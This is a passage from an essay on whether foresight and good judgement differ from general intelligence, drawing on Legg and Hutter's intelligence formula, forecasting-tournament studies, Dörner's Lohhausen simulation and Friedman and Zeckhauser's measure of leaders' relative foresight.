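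Other readers replied that intelligence can contribute a lot to power even if the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, because charisma, risk tolerance and the desire for power matter too. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose power depends equally on five unrelated traits, including intelligence, and each follows a bell curve. Intelligence would then correlate with power at 1/√5, or about 0.45, which is strong by the standards of psychology. Yet the most powerful person in a city of a million would typically be only in about the top 2% for intelligence, with roughly 17,000 residents more intelligent than them.

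The same arithmetic limits what Patel can infer about machines. People differ fairly little in intelligence, so other traits often decide who wins. Several readers argued that a much larger gap could matter more, and one compared it to the gap between humans and lions. Another argued that an AI could run as thousands of nearly identical copies that pursue the same goals. Such a system would have less need to win others' trust, though it would still have to deal with the people who own factories and power stations.

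### What foresight leaves out

Patel's two definitions are not the only ones. A person can have foresight without being powerful or good at physics. The reader who mentioned the thousands of copies thinks that a brilliant physicist may be an idiot about how society works and what opportunities it offers, and that Trump has authority but little sense of what it makes possible. If so, they would miss different options.

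Reaching goals takes resources, drive and luck as well as foresight, so someone can understand their strategic options well and still fail. Suppose a hundred people find the best course open to them, correctly give it a 60% chance of success, and take it. About forty of them will fail, even though their judgement was as good as that of the other sixty. A poor woman may see exactly how to make a fortune but be unable to borrow the capital she needs. Most physicists don't hold great power, partly because they have never sought it.

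Because foresight concerns the options open to a particular person, we can judge it by comparing what people got with the most they could have got. If a shopkeeper's best option was worth 10 and she chose one worth 9, she missed a tenth. If a dictator's best option was worth 1,000 and he chose one worth 500, he missed half. He achieved far more than she did, but she chose better. This comparison isn't entirely fair to him, since a dictator has many more options to consider. It also requires knowing what the best option was, and hardly anybody knows that for a dictator.

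Trevithick's case is less clear. He may have been poor because of bad luck or dishonest partners, or because he was like the engineer.

### Equal starting positions

Patel's objection works against the informal slogan, but Legg and Hutter have a good answer to it in their formula, which compares agents in the same environments with the same available actions. Stalin's office, his secret police and his files on his colleagues would all be part of the environment. To compare him with a physicist, we would have to give the physicist the same office and police, and see who collected more reward. We would then have to repeat the comparison in other environments, such as a prison cell, a chess tournament and a failing café.

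The same answer appears in a discussion below *Belief in Intelligence*. Asked how intelligence differs from wealth and power, one commenter replies that wealth lies outside the agent and can be lost when the surroundings change, whereas intelligence stays the same. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from MIRI, the AI-safety institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, describes intelligence as the kind of power that doesn't depend on physical strength or the details of one's environment. On this account, Patel is right that intelligence is a kind of power, but it is the kind that Stalin could have kept in exile.

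The formula also gives almost no credit for skill in a single complex environment. If Stalin was good at Soviet politics and little else, he was a specialist like Deep Blue. If describing the politics of the Communist Party takes 1,000 more bits than describing noughts and crosses, the formula gives the party's politics about 10³⁰¹ times less weight. General skill in complex environments can still count, because there are so many of them.

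Luck mostly disappears as well, because V is an average. Legg and Hutter give the example of a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note if the player says yes. After a few rounds any sensible player says yes every time, but the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. A dim player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no in that round and live. Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck" and say that yes is still the intelligent answer. If the exception takes ten more bits to describe, the deadly game has 1/1,024 of the weight of the ordinary one, so saying yes gives a higher score overall.

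I think this refutes the charge that the formula fails to distinguish intelligence from power. It also brings what the formula measures closer to foresight, because when two agents have the same goal, surroundings and possible actions, only their choices can make a difference to how well they do. An agent with a fixed list of actions still has to generate options. With two actions and twenty rounds, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences, and the agent has to find a good one.

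The answer is harder to apply to people, since we can't test how a physicist would have done in Stalin's position in 1922. We see only what people achieve from unequal starting points, and have to guess how much of it was due to their choices. Patel's objection is a fair warning that those guesses often go wrong.

It is also unclear where to draw the line between a person and the environment. If a leader's charisma belongs to the environment, a fair comparison would have to give the physicist the same voice and presence. If it belongs to the leader, his power to move a crowd counts towards his intelligence. This problem arises constantly for people, because not everyone can choose an action such as "make a rousing speech". It doesn't arise in the mathematical framework, where an action is just a symbol, such as "up" or "down", that every agent can send equally well.

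### Weakness of will

Equal starting positions don't equalise willpower, which is inside the agent. A Machine C could correctly work out that climbing the slide earns more than resting, and still rest. It would earn 1/16 in that game, the same as Machine A, which never recognised the advantage of climbing. Someone who defines intelligence as foresight would say that Machine C judged the situation better. Legg and Hutter assess an agent only by its performance, so they would rate the two machines equally on the slide.

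They also argue that if an agent never uses its intelligence to affect anything, that intelligence is unobservable and has no practical consequence. But judgement can be observable and useful even when the person who has it doesn't act on it. A man who knows that he should see a doctor and keeps putting it off can tell his friends what he ought to do, and they may benefit from hearing it.

The formula can partly accommodate his view. The set E contains every computable environment with limited rewards, including games in which the agent earns reward by giving good advice. Machine C might do well in those games, where Machine A would do badly, so Machine C could have the higher total score, though a lower one than a machine that both judged correctly and acted on its judgement.

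One could also argue that the man is getting what he wants, because he cares more about avoiding an unpleasant afternoon than about his health. That may be true of some people who procrastinate, but many sincerely regret it and pay for gym memberships or deadlines to force themselves to act. If people's behaviour always revealed their real goals, nobody could be weak-willed, and it would be hard to explain why these people spend the money.

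Bostrom's definition fits these people more easily, because skill at planning doesn't include carrying out the plan. A town could reasonably take such a man's advice about its water supply but would be unwise to put him in charge of the repairs. If we call what makes his advice good "intelligence", the word means something closer to foresight than to success in reaching goals.

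## Whether foresight separates from general ability in people

Suppose a thousand people take an IQ test and a current affairs quiz, then spend a year forecasting world events. If foresight is general ability plus knowledge, their two scores should predict most of the lasting differences in how well they forecast. If practical judgement is a separate ability, people with the same two scores should still differ, and the same people should do better year after year. For Musk's view to hold, people who are good at predicting elections must also be good at predicting oil prices, because otherwise "intelligence" would not refer to a single ability. Legg and Hutter's definition is compatible with either result, because it counts anything that helps an agent reach its goals as intelligence.

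Forecasting tournaments come close to this experiment. The organisers write the questions, so contestants never have to think of options, but the tournaments produce a great many scored judgements.

### Reading a correlation

The correlation between two sets of scores can be much smaller than the correlation between the abilities behind them. A correlation of 0.25 between IQ and forecasting accuracy means that they share only about 6% of their variation (0.25² = 0.0625), but this is weaker evidence that the two abilities are different than it seems.

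One reason is measurement error. A test's *reliability* is the expected correlation between scores on two equally good versions of it. If an IQ test has a reliability of 0.8 and a forecasting score has a reliability of 0.5, even perfectly correlated abilities would produce a correlation of only √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63 between the scores. Spearman's correction divides the observed correlation by this ceiling. An observed correlation of 0.25 then becomes 0.25 / 0.63 = 0.40, which raises the shared variation from 6% to 16%.

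The other reason is that clever people volunteer for forecasting tournaments. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, imagine a tournament that admits only people with IQs above 140. IQ would probably predict little there, because the contestants would hardly differ in it. If scores vary *u* times as widely in the whole population as in the sample, a standard correction turns a correlation of *r* into

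ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)).

With r = 0.40 and u = 1.5, the corrected correlation is 0.55, which accounts for 30% of the variation. The correction assumes that extra IQ points help ordinary people as much as they help the clever volunteers, and checking this would require testing ordinary people.

### A tournament with 743 forecasters

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. An American intelligence research agency chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012. The forecasters all had at least a bachelor's degree. Before each forecasting season, they took reasoning tests, a political knowledge quiz and questionnaires about how they think. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to training in probability, and some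 to teams.

Forecasting skill was fairly stable. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters, and these groups stayed about half a standard deviation apart on the remaining questions. People who forecast well about one region also tended to forecast well about others, and those who did well on short questions tended to do well on long ones. This supports Musk's view within world politics, but it doesn't show that someone who predicts Greek debt ratings well also chooses jobs well.

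The table gives the main correlations with accuracy. A positive number means that people who scored higher, or who were trained or put in a team, forecast better.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reasoning tests, combined | 0.22 |
| Political knowledge, combined | 0.22 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Training in probability | 0.17 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
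| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |

Ability, knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10% of the variation in accuracy. Training and teamwork explained about 12%, and the two measures of effort about 29%. All seven factors together explained 41%, less than the sum because the groups explain some of the same variation.

The reductive view is partly right, since ability and knowledge both predicted accuracy, but neither predicted it strongly. The accuracy scores had a reliability of 0.88, so noise in them can't be the main reason. Even after correcting for the reliability of all the measures, ability and knowledge explain only about 15% of the variance in accuracy. They were also nearly independent of each other, as scores on Raven's matrices, a test in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, correlated with the two knowledge quizzes at only 0.05 and 0.08.

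The forecasters' restricted range of ability probably accounts for some of the gap. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on Raven's matrices, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. On a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, the forecasters did about as well as students at MIT. The numeracy test was so easy that at least 86% of the forecasters got each of its three questions right. Its reliability was only 0.11, so its correlation of 0.09 with accuracy is almost no evidence about whether numeracy matters.

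The strongest predictor of accuracy was how often people revised their forecasts. Frequent updating may reflect good judgement, but it also gives forecasters more information, because someone who returns to a question in March knows what happened in February. When Mellers and colleagues scored only people's first forecasts, the advantage of frequent updating disappeared, while the other associations remained strong. Some of what looks like foresight in a tournament is therefore diligence, which few people would call a kind of intelligence.

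The effect of teamwork is easier to interpret because participants were assigned at random. A team is unlikely to make its members more intelligent, but it can give them articles, arguments and a reason to try harder. The articles and arguments are like Colin's map of the moor, which improved his judgement without changing his ability.

Raven's matrices also predicted accuracy less well as the tournament went on, with a correlation of 0.22 for the first 50 questions and 0.10 for the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had proposed beforehand that such a decline would suggest that practice evens out differences in intelligence. The decline fits Aristotle's claim that experience gives people "an eye", but it fits the reductive view equally well if the gain from practice was knowledge.

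These results also depend on how researchers score forecasts. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, argue that late errors should count more than early ones, because forecasting gets easier as an event approaches. They rescored 9,694 forecasters on 498 questions from a four-year tournament. The new scores ranked people differently and had a different pattern of correlations with 29 other variables. Under the new scoring, training and teamwork may not improve foresight. The paper defines foresight as a kind of predictive accuracy, which is narrower than this report's definition.

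### What a track record adds

A stronger test of the reductive view is whether people's past accuracy predicts their future accuracy better than their ability and knowledge do. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) examined this in two seasons of a later tournament. The first had 326 volunteers and 188 questions, and the second had 547 paid online workers and 398 questions.

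Reasoning tests, knowledge quizzes, thinking styles, age, gender and education together explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters in the first season and 11% in the second. Adding each person's results on 80 questions raised the first season's figure to 57%, and adding results on 200 questions raised the second's to 53%. Those two figures use a method that adjusts for the difficulty and timing of each question. Using simple averages of past accuracy instead gave 34% and 41%. Results on only 20 resolved questions predicted accuracy better than the tests did.

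Forecasters therefore differ in some lasting way that the tests miss. This is probably the best evidence from tournaments that judgement is a distinct ability, but the difference could also come from habit or knowledge. A chess player's past results predict her next ones much better than her IQ does, yet few people would infer that she has a special mental faculty for chess. In the first season, the number of forecasts people made was a better predictor than their past accuracy until about 40 questions had resolved, which again suggests that diligence matters.

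The study was also a poor test of the claim about knowledge, because its political knowledge quiz had a reliability of 0.44 in the first season and zero in the second. A quiz with zero reliability doesn't measure anything consistently, so adding it to the model can't show how much knowledge contributes. A defender of the reductive view could reasonably ask for a better quiz before abandoning that view.

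Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed 89 correlations from 16 papers on how to identify good forecasters. The median correlation with accuracy was 0.20, excluding measures of past accuracy, and reasoning tests mostly fell between 0.15 and 0.30. They also analysed 515 people who forecast alone in the series of tournaments that Mellers studied. Self-rated expertise had no correlation with accuracy, and having an advanced degree had almost none (0.01). People who described themselves as conscientious did slightly worse.

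Combined scores on four reasoning tests correlated at 0.27 with accuracy in this group. The combined scores had a reliability of 0.62, and people's accuracy on one half of their questions correlated at 0.74 with their accuracy on the other half. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.27 / √(0.62 × 0.74) = 0.40, the same as in the invented example.

If that figure held in general, more than a fifth of people in the top tenth for general ability would, like the engineer, be below average at forecasting. With the correlation of 0.7 used in an earlier illustration, they would be one in twenty. If restricted range has hidden part of the relationship and the true correlation is 0.55, they would be about one in eight, which is still not rare.

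The analysis also found that accuracy on one set of questions correlated more strongly with resolution (the skill of telling likely events from unlikely ones) on another set than with calibration (0.57 versus 0.36). This is encouraging for anyone who wants forecasters as advisers, because a badly calibrated adviser like Omar can still rank the options correctly.

When Atanasov and Himmelstein had a statistical procedure choose among the predictors, it gave the reasoning tests almost no weight. It relied mostly on how close a person's first estimates were to the crowd's, how far they were from an even split, and how the person revised them. Intelligence could still matter. Intelligent people may forecast well because they make sensible first estimates, and if so, the reasoning tests would add little once those estimates are known.

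### Other kinds of judgement

Foresight would be more convincing as an ability if it also improved people's judgements outside forecasting tournaments. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested this in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, using two surveys of about 340 people each. The surveys compared "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of a tournament's contestants each year, with ordinary forecasters and undergraduates.

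In one problem, 1,000 people took an HIV test. All 10 who had the virus tested positive, but so did 40 who did not. Participants had to work out the chance that a new person who tests positive has HIV. The answer is 20%, because 10 of the 50 positive results were correct. About 78% of superforecasters got this right, compared with 49% of ordinary forecasters and 44% of undergraduates. Superforecasters also did better on four harder problems of the same kind. In another task, 77% of superforecasters chose the more informative of two medical tests, compared with 63% of ordinary forecasters and 54% of undergraduates.

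The researchers combined each person's results into a single score. Its correlation with being a superforecaster was 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other, and correcting for unreliability raised these to 0.73 and 0.84. The increases are large because the reliability of the combined scores was only about 0.4 and 0.5. The correlations are also larger than they would be in an ordinary crowd, because they come from comparing an elite group with much weaker ones.

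The study suggests that good judgement carries over from one task to another. It doesn't show that good judgement is separate from *g*, because it did not match the groups for intelligence, and earlier research had found superforecasters to be more intelligent than the average forecaster. The superforecasters had also worked in teams, while the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and without training. On the probability problems, superforecasters who got the answer wrong were usually about as far off as others who got it wrong. This suggests that the groups differed mainly in whether people knew the right method, which supports the reductive view. Mellers, Baker and colleagues, however, conclude that intelligence is related to good judgement but "certainly not identical" to it.

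Himmelstein, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, make a stronger claim that forecasting skill is separate from general intelligence. Their one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, and some of its tasks predict accuracy beyond what more traditional measures of general intelligence predict. These tasks include Bayesian reasoning (revising probabilities correctly in light of evidence) and sensitivity to how common things are in general. The 75% is less impressive because the test includes forecasting questions, which are unsurprisingly good predictors of accuracy on other forecasting questions.

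The result about specialised tasks is more interesting because it passes the predictive test of distinctness, although adding a second imperfect measure of *g* to the first would also improve prediction. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* lists recognising and extrapolating patterns among the abilities that forecasting needs beyond general fluid intelligence, but this is very close to what Raven's matrices test. Skill with probability is a better candidate for a distinct ability. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025) developed a questionnaire on how well people understand and apply the rules of probability, described in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*. In results that Atanasov and Himmelstein cite, its 18-question version correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.50, compared with 0.34 for a test of completing number series.

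On the reductive view, this skill can count as knowledge, since people can learn the rules of probability from a textbook. Unlike the café owner's knowledge of his street, it helps with almost any uncertain question. If good foresight consists largely of such knowledge, schools could teach much of it.

Researchers may not need to settle whether foresight and general ability are separate in order to identify good forecasters. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) combine tests as different as Raven's matrices, Bayesian updating and decision-making competence into a single score for each person. They first fitted their model to 170 people recruited on Facebook, then used a second study of more than 1,000. Scores from the selected tests were highly related to accuracy on forecasts that had not been used to fit the model. Merkle and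 colleagues call the assumption of a single proficiency "surely incorrect", but they make it because one score is convenient and estimates of several abilities would be noisier.

### Expectations in the wider population

Surveys of ordinary people avoid much of the problem of restricted range. Chris Dawson of the University of Bath studied a nationally representative sample of 3,946 people over 50 in England who had estimated their chances of living to a given age. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Smarter Minds Predict Better*, people with higher IQs made substantially smaller errors and gave less noisy estimates.

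Dawson also used genetic data to investigate cause and effect. People inherit their genes before they form any expectations, so if those with gene variants linked to higher IQ make better estimates, the estimates can't have caused the genetic difference. In the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions*, Dawson says lower cognitive ability "may causally contribute" to biased judgements. The variants are also linked to education, so the benefit may come partly through schooling, which would again suggest general ability plus knowledge.

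A weakness of the study is how it defines an error. PsyPost's *People with higher intelligence make more accurate predictions about their lifespan* explains that Dawson compared each answer with a statistical forecast based on national life expectancy. A woman who gives herself a low chance of reaching 85 because she has a serious heart condition would therefore seem wrong, even if she has judged her own case well.

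*IQ, Expectations, and Choice* reports a similar pattern for inflation. In a large, representative population of men, forecast errors fell steadily as verbal and quantitative IQ rose, and neither education nor income explained this. Men with low IQs also knew less about what inflation is and associated it with the prices of particular goods. This fits the reductive view, in which ability works by helping people acquire the concepts they need.

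Estimating inflation or one's own lifespan involves little choice, but *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023) comes closer to the decisions the engineer got wrong. It compared what 36,312 people in Britain expected to happen to their finances with what did happen, each year for a decade, and concluded that unrealistic optimism is partly a consequence of low cognitive ability. According to the argument about character, wishes distort judgement about money but not about triangles, so foresight should separate from abstract reasoning. But if people who reason better are also less prone to wishful thinking, the two will be more closely related than that argument suggests.

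### Decisions, rivals and a simulated town

Some tests ask people to choose what to do rather than predict what will happen. Tests of decision-making competence measure, for example, whether people give up a failing investment, or whether they change their minds when someone rewords the same choice. In *General mental ability and decision-making competence* (2019), Blacksmith and colleagues concluded that the two abilities are distinct in theory but empirically redundant. Psychologists who treat decision-making competence as a separate ability therefore risk the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things differ because they have different names.

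The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, a battery of about 20 tests by Stanovich, West and Toplak, correlates at about 0.70 with a composite similar to IQ, so the two share almost half their variance. Individual tests of rational thinking correlate less strongly with IQ, at only 0.20 to 0.35 according to Mellers, Baker and colleagues.

Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. Suppose each of 20 tasks correlates with *g* at 0.3, and with each of the others at 0.2. Then the total score correlates with *g* at

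(20 × 0.3) / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.2) = 0.61.

Adding up scores on several decision tasks averages out what is peculiar to each task and much of the measurement error, leaving what the tasks have in common. So a low correlation between IQ and one task is weak evidence that judgement is separate from *g*. The same may be true of a single forecasting question, but averaging over a hundred questions removes much of the noise, so the low correlations in tournaments are harder to dismiss.

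Another possible exception is skill at anticipating opponents, which Levine, Bernard and Nagel (2017) call "strategic IQ" and distinguish from analytic skill. A well-known guessing game shows how the two could differ. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Nobody should pick more than 67, because two-thirds of the average can't be higher than that. If everyone realises this, nobody should pick more than 44, and so on down to 0.

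A player who follows this reasoning to the end and picks 0 will usually lose, because most people stop much earlier. If the average is 36, the winning number is 24. To win, a player has to judge how far other people will think, which Raven's matrices don't test. But intelligent players may learn this faster after a few rounds. The game therefore shows that the two skills are conceptually distinct, but not how often people have one without the other.

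The test that most resembles running something real is a simulation study that the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues published in 1983. In it, 48 people each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town modelled on a computer with more than 2,000 variables. The mayors had wide powers and only a vague instruction to look after the town's welfare. They had to decide for themselves what needed attention, think of measures, and anticipate side effects, so the task involved all three parts of foresight. Their intelligence test scores did not predict how well they did.

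That result does not seem to be typical. If it were, it would strongly support the view that practical judgement is its own ability. In 2015, Stadler and colleagues combined 47 studies of intelligence and complex problem solving, with 13,740 participants in total, and found an average correlation of 0.43. This means the two shared about 19% of their variance, before any correction for unreliability. The correlation was highest for the newest kind of test, which gives each person several small simulations instead of one large one.

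The newer tests could correlate more strongly with intelligence for two reasons. The first is that several small simulations should give a more reliable score, since one early mistake can't ruin the whole result, and Dörner's finding may have been mostly noise. The second is that a small simulation with a handful of variables and a clear target is much more like an IQ test than Lohhausen was, so making the test more reliable may have removed the part that required the most judgement.

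Researchers could test this by having the same people run several large simulated towns, each with different problems. If the same people succeeded every time, and neither IQ scores nor knowledge of town government predicted who did well, that would be strong evidence against the reductive view. If the rankings changed from town to town, results from Lohhausen would be weak evidence about anyone's judgement.

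## Whether strategic judgement is more than forecasting

The people playing mayor in Dörner's simulation had to work out for themselves what was wrong with their town, whereas contestants in a forecasting tournament get their questions from the organisers. This difference hardly matters if strategic judgement is mostly forecasting, and the modest correlations between IQ and accuracy in tournaments then apply to strategic judgement as a whole. But if forecasting is only a small part of it, we know little about the rest, which the tournaments haven't measured.

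### How much of judgement is forecasting

In 2020, members of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good, argued about this online. One of them, Linch, asked how skill at forecasting differs from good judgement. Another member answered that forecasting is perhaps 1% of good judgement, and listed nearly forty components of good judgement, including setting an agenda, brainstorming, knowing whom to trust and knowing how much effort a decision deserves. Linch replied that many of these belong to forecasting too.

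It matters more whether the items on the list can be restated as forecasts than how many there are, since anyone can lengthen a list by dividing its items. Weighing the pros and cons of a plan means estimating what would happen with it and without it. Knowing whom to trust means predicting who will turn out to be right. Even deciding how long to think means predicting whether more thought would change the answer.

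Thinking of questions is different from choosing among them. A hospital manager could choose her questions by forecasting which ones will be worth the effort, but she first needs some questions to compare. If she asks where to look for them, somebody had to think of that question too. As in Kant's argument about rules, at some point she has to notice something without first forecasting that it will be worth noticing.

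Another participant in the exchange used the word "judgement" only for weighing trade-offs. A council could have a perfect forecast of how much traffic a bypass will remove and how much woodland it will destroy, and still not know whether to build it. Deciding therefore takes more than forecasting, but this doesn't separate forecasting from foresight, because foresight takes the agent's aims as given.

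In *Collection of definitions of "good judgement"*, Linch divides good judgement into forming good enough models of the world and making good decisions with them. Forecasting directly concerns only the models. Even there, Linch thinks, it leaves out whether the questions are worth asking. It also leaves out whether someone is right where others are wrong, which often matters more in science and start-ups than being right in general.

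Suppose two investors look at the same 100 start-ups. One company has a 50% chance of success and the others each have 10%, but the market prices them all at 10%, so a winning bet pays ten times the stake. Ann gives every company 10%. Bo gives the exceptional company 50%, but he also gives 40% to twenty ordinary ones. Ann's expected Brier score is 0.093 and Bo's is 0.110 (lower is better), so she is the better forecaster. But if each of them can back only one company, Bo picks the exceptional one, and his expected payout is five times his stake. Ann can't tell the companies apart, so she will roughly break even on average.

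The problem is with the scoring more than with forecasting, since organisers could score contestants on their top picks. That score still couldn't cover companies a contestant never thought to look at.

### Three definitions of good judgement

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defines good judgement as mental processes that tend to lead to good decisions. Its main ingredients are an understanding of the world, which includes calibrated estimates, and heuristics, or rules of thumb. His example is a manager deciding whether her company should publish a snappy advert that contains a small inaccuracy. The rule "don't lie" counts against publishing it, and "have snappy adverts" counts in favour. She also has a gut feeling, a spreadsheet, and advice from her partner and a professional marketer. She has to judge how much weight to give each, and Cotton-Barratt thinks people almost always do this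 with another rule of thumb, because nobody has time to calculate everything.

The rule "Don't lie" is not a forecast, but he hopes that such rules originally came from somebody's experience. A rule that did works like a forecast somebody has already made, in this case that companies that lie in adverts usually regret it. Using the rule saves effort, but it fails when circumstances have changed since people learned it.

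Benjamin Todd prefers a narrower definition. In *Notes on good judgement and how to develop it*, written for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, he calls judgement "the ability to weigh complex information and reach calibrated conclusions". He complains that broader definitions make judgement important almost by definition. He treats intelligence as more like processing speed, and strategic thinking as a separate skill of setting priorities and making plans. Todd thinks people who improve at forecasting will probably improve their judgement too, but he counts picking the right questions as part of judgement, and forecasting doesn't cover that.

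The AI-safety researcher Buck Shlegeris comes closest to describing foresight. He says that people with good judgement spot the important questions, make good quick guesses, have a sense of which plans are likely to work, and know when they are out of their depth. They also rarely make choices that look absurd in retrospect. By this description, the engineer who sued her landlord for less than her lawyer charged lacked good judgement, however good her Brier score was.

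None of the three definitions includes thinking of new courses of action. 80,000 Hours suggests that a team may need some people who come up with creative ideas and argue for them even when the ideas are probably wrong, which may be easier for overconfident people. When a 2020 survey asked leaders in the movement which of ten traits they most wanted in new members, judgement came first and creativity last. By good judgement, then, these writers mostly mean skill at assessing options and choosing questions. Tournaments test the first skill fairly well but don't test the second. Foresight also requires thinking of new options, so even a perfect test of good judgement in these writers' sense would miss part of foresight.

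### Learning without feedback

The AI researcher Neel Nanda argues in *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* that skill at research is only weak evidence of skill at strategy. He studies the inner workings of neural networks, and after his talks people ask him whether this work will help make AI safe. He thinks they take his answers far too seriously.

Nanda's main reason is that experiments correct a researcher's mistakes, whereas strategy offers little feedback. Some researchers do well when they get feedback, but form bad views about the larger picture and keep them because they never see enough evidence to change their minds. Strategy also needs knowledge that most researchers were not hired for, such as what governments and companies are likely to do. Nanda gives more weight to ground-breaking research, especially if someone has done it more than once. But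 he says even this shows that someone can pursue ambitious goals, not that they can tell which goals will matter.

His conclusion holds even if the two skills are fairly closely related. If they correlate at 0.4 in a field of 1,000 people, the best researcher will typically be only about the hundredth-best strategist.

The argument could mean that strategy takes the same ability as research, but that researchers have had too little useful practice at it. It could also mean that doing well without feedback is a separate ability. Nanda leans towards the second reading, since he calls doing well without feedback a harder and rarer skill and says that people vary a lot in it.

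Most of what he describes fits the first, reductive reading equally well, since on that reading poor judgement comes from scarce feedback and missing knowledge.

One way to tell the readings apart would be to give strong researchers hundreds of old business and diplomatic decisions to judge, and tell them after each answer what actually happened. If they had only lacked practice, they should improve quickly. But the difficulty is in judging well without that feedback, so to test for Nanda's rarer skill, the experimenter would have to withhold the results until the end and then check whether the same people had done well in several unfamiliar fields.

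Without such a test, it is hard to know that people differ much in this skill. If a strategist can't find out whether she was right, neither can the people who think she has good judgement. Nanda advises people to ask what evidence they have that someone is good at strategy, and the same question applies to his claim that some people are much better at it than others.

### Comparing leaders with their advisers

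The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser have proposed a way to get some of this evidence for political leaders. In *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion*, they point out that counting successes is not an adequate measure. A 60% chance of winning $10 succeeds more often than a 20% chance of winning $100, but it is worth $6 on average, compared with $20. We can add up the money in poker, but nobody can objectively say how much a rescued hostage or a reputation for resolve is worth in foreign policy.

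Whether an event happened is easier to agree on, so they look only at leaders' predictions. Because raw Brier scores favour leaders who face easy questions, Friedman and Zeckhauser compare each leader with people who faced the same question. They call the result *relative foresight*, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a decision and an outcome that people can check later.
2. Find out what the leader, and others with similar information, expected beforehand.
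3. Once the outcome is known, calculate everyone's Brier score.
4. Take the difference between the leader's score and the group's average, and divide it by the standard deviation of the group's scores.
5. Do the same for other decisions and average the results.

This guards against hindsight because it doesn't rely on judgements about what a sensible leader should have known. A critic who says a disaster was obvious has to show that someone involved in the decision expected it.

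In 2011, President Obama had to decide whether to send troops to a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might be living. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit put the chance that he was there at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. Most other estimates were around 70% or 80%. A team assigned to be sceptical said 40%, and Obama said it was fifty-fifty.

| Estimate | Brier score if bin Laden was there | Brier score if he was not |
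|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% (Obama) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Bin Laden was there, so Obama's score was (0.250 − 0.150) / 0.135 = 0.74 standard deviations worse than average. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore count one of Obama's most famous successes as weak evidence against his foresight.

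The evidence from a single decision is very weak. If the compound had been empty, the same estimate would have put Obama 0.79 standard deviations ahead. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a leader who correctly sees a 75% chance of success where the typical adviser sees 50%. He will look worse than the adviser in one case out of four. Averaging over more decisions helps, but after ten such decisions he would still have the worse total score about 22% of the time, and few presidents face ten comparable decisions for which people wrote down their estimates.

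The fourth step also introduces a bias. If the evidence supported a 60% chance that bin Laden was there, Obama's expected Brier score was 0.25 and the group's was 0.28, so he was the better forecaster. But on average the standardised measure would rate him 0.12 standard deviations worse than the group. Most of the group gave high estimates, so when those estimates are right, the scores bunch together and a slightly worse score is many standard deviations from the average. Comparing unstandardised scores would remove this bias, but adding more cases wouldn't.

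The second case is Obama's 2009 decision to send 30,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan, which failed to contain the Taliban. Friedman and Zeckhauser credit him with good relative foresight because he doubted the plan more than his generals did. But nobody recorded any probabilities, and some of the evidence comes from his 2020 memoir. They find the memoir credible because it makes his decision look questionable. That is reasonable, but a politician may also want readers to know that he doubted a plan that failed. Obama also looks less perceptive when compared with Vice President Joe Biden, who opposed the plan, than when compared with the generals.

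Relative foresight measures how well someone judges a plan's chances, but not the ability to come up with the plan. The clearest example is Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president who attacked Israel in 1973. Most of his military advisers thought Egypt couldn't force Israel to make concessions. Sadat was more hopeful, although one account says he put the chance of success no higher than 30%. He turned out to be right, so he scores well. But the score doesn't reflect what distinguished him, which was the idea that capturing a small piece of territory might be enough to open negotiations.

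It also penalises leaders for choosing good advisers. A president who appoints excellent analysts and is slightly less accurate than they are will score worse than one who appoints flatterers and is slightly more accurate than they are. Yet Shlegeris's definition of good judgement includes knowing whom to trust. For similar reasons, Friedman and Zeckhauser say that their measure can't rank leaders who worked with different teams on different problems. They conclude that strategy may be "mostly an illusion" for researchers who want to avoid value judgements and subjective probabilities. This seems too pessimistic, since a value judgement that nearly everyone shares, such as that the Afghan plan turned out badly, is often good enough.

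### Students and founders

Business researchers use "strategic foresight" to mean the ability to predict strategic outcomes, which is narrower than what this report means by foresight. Csaszar and Laureiro-Martínez (2018) tested 358 business students and found that those who thought about more aspects of a venture predicted better, and so did those whose way of thinking about it matched the consensus. The first result is plausible, since an investor who thinks only about customers may not notice that a rival could easily copy the product.

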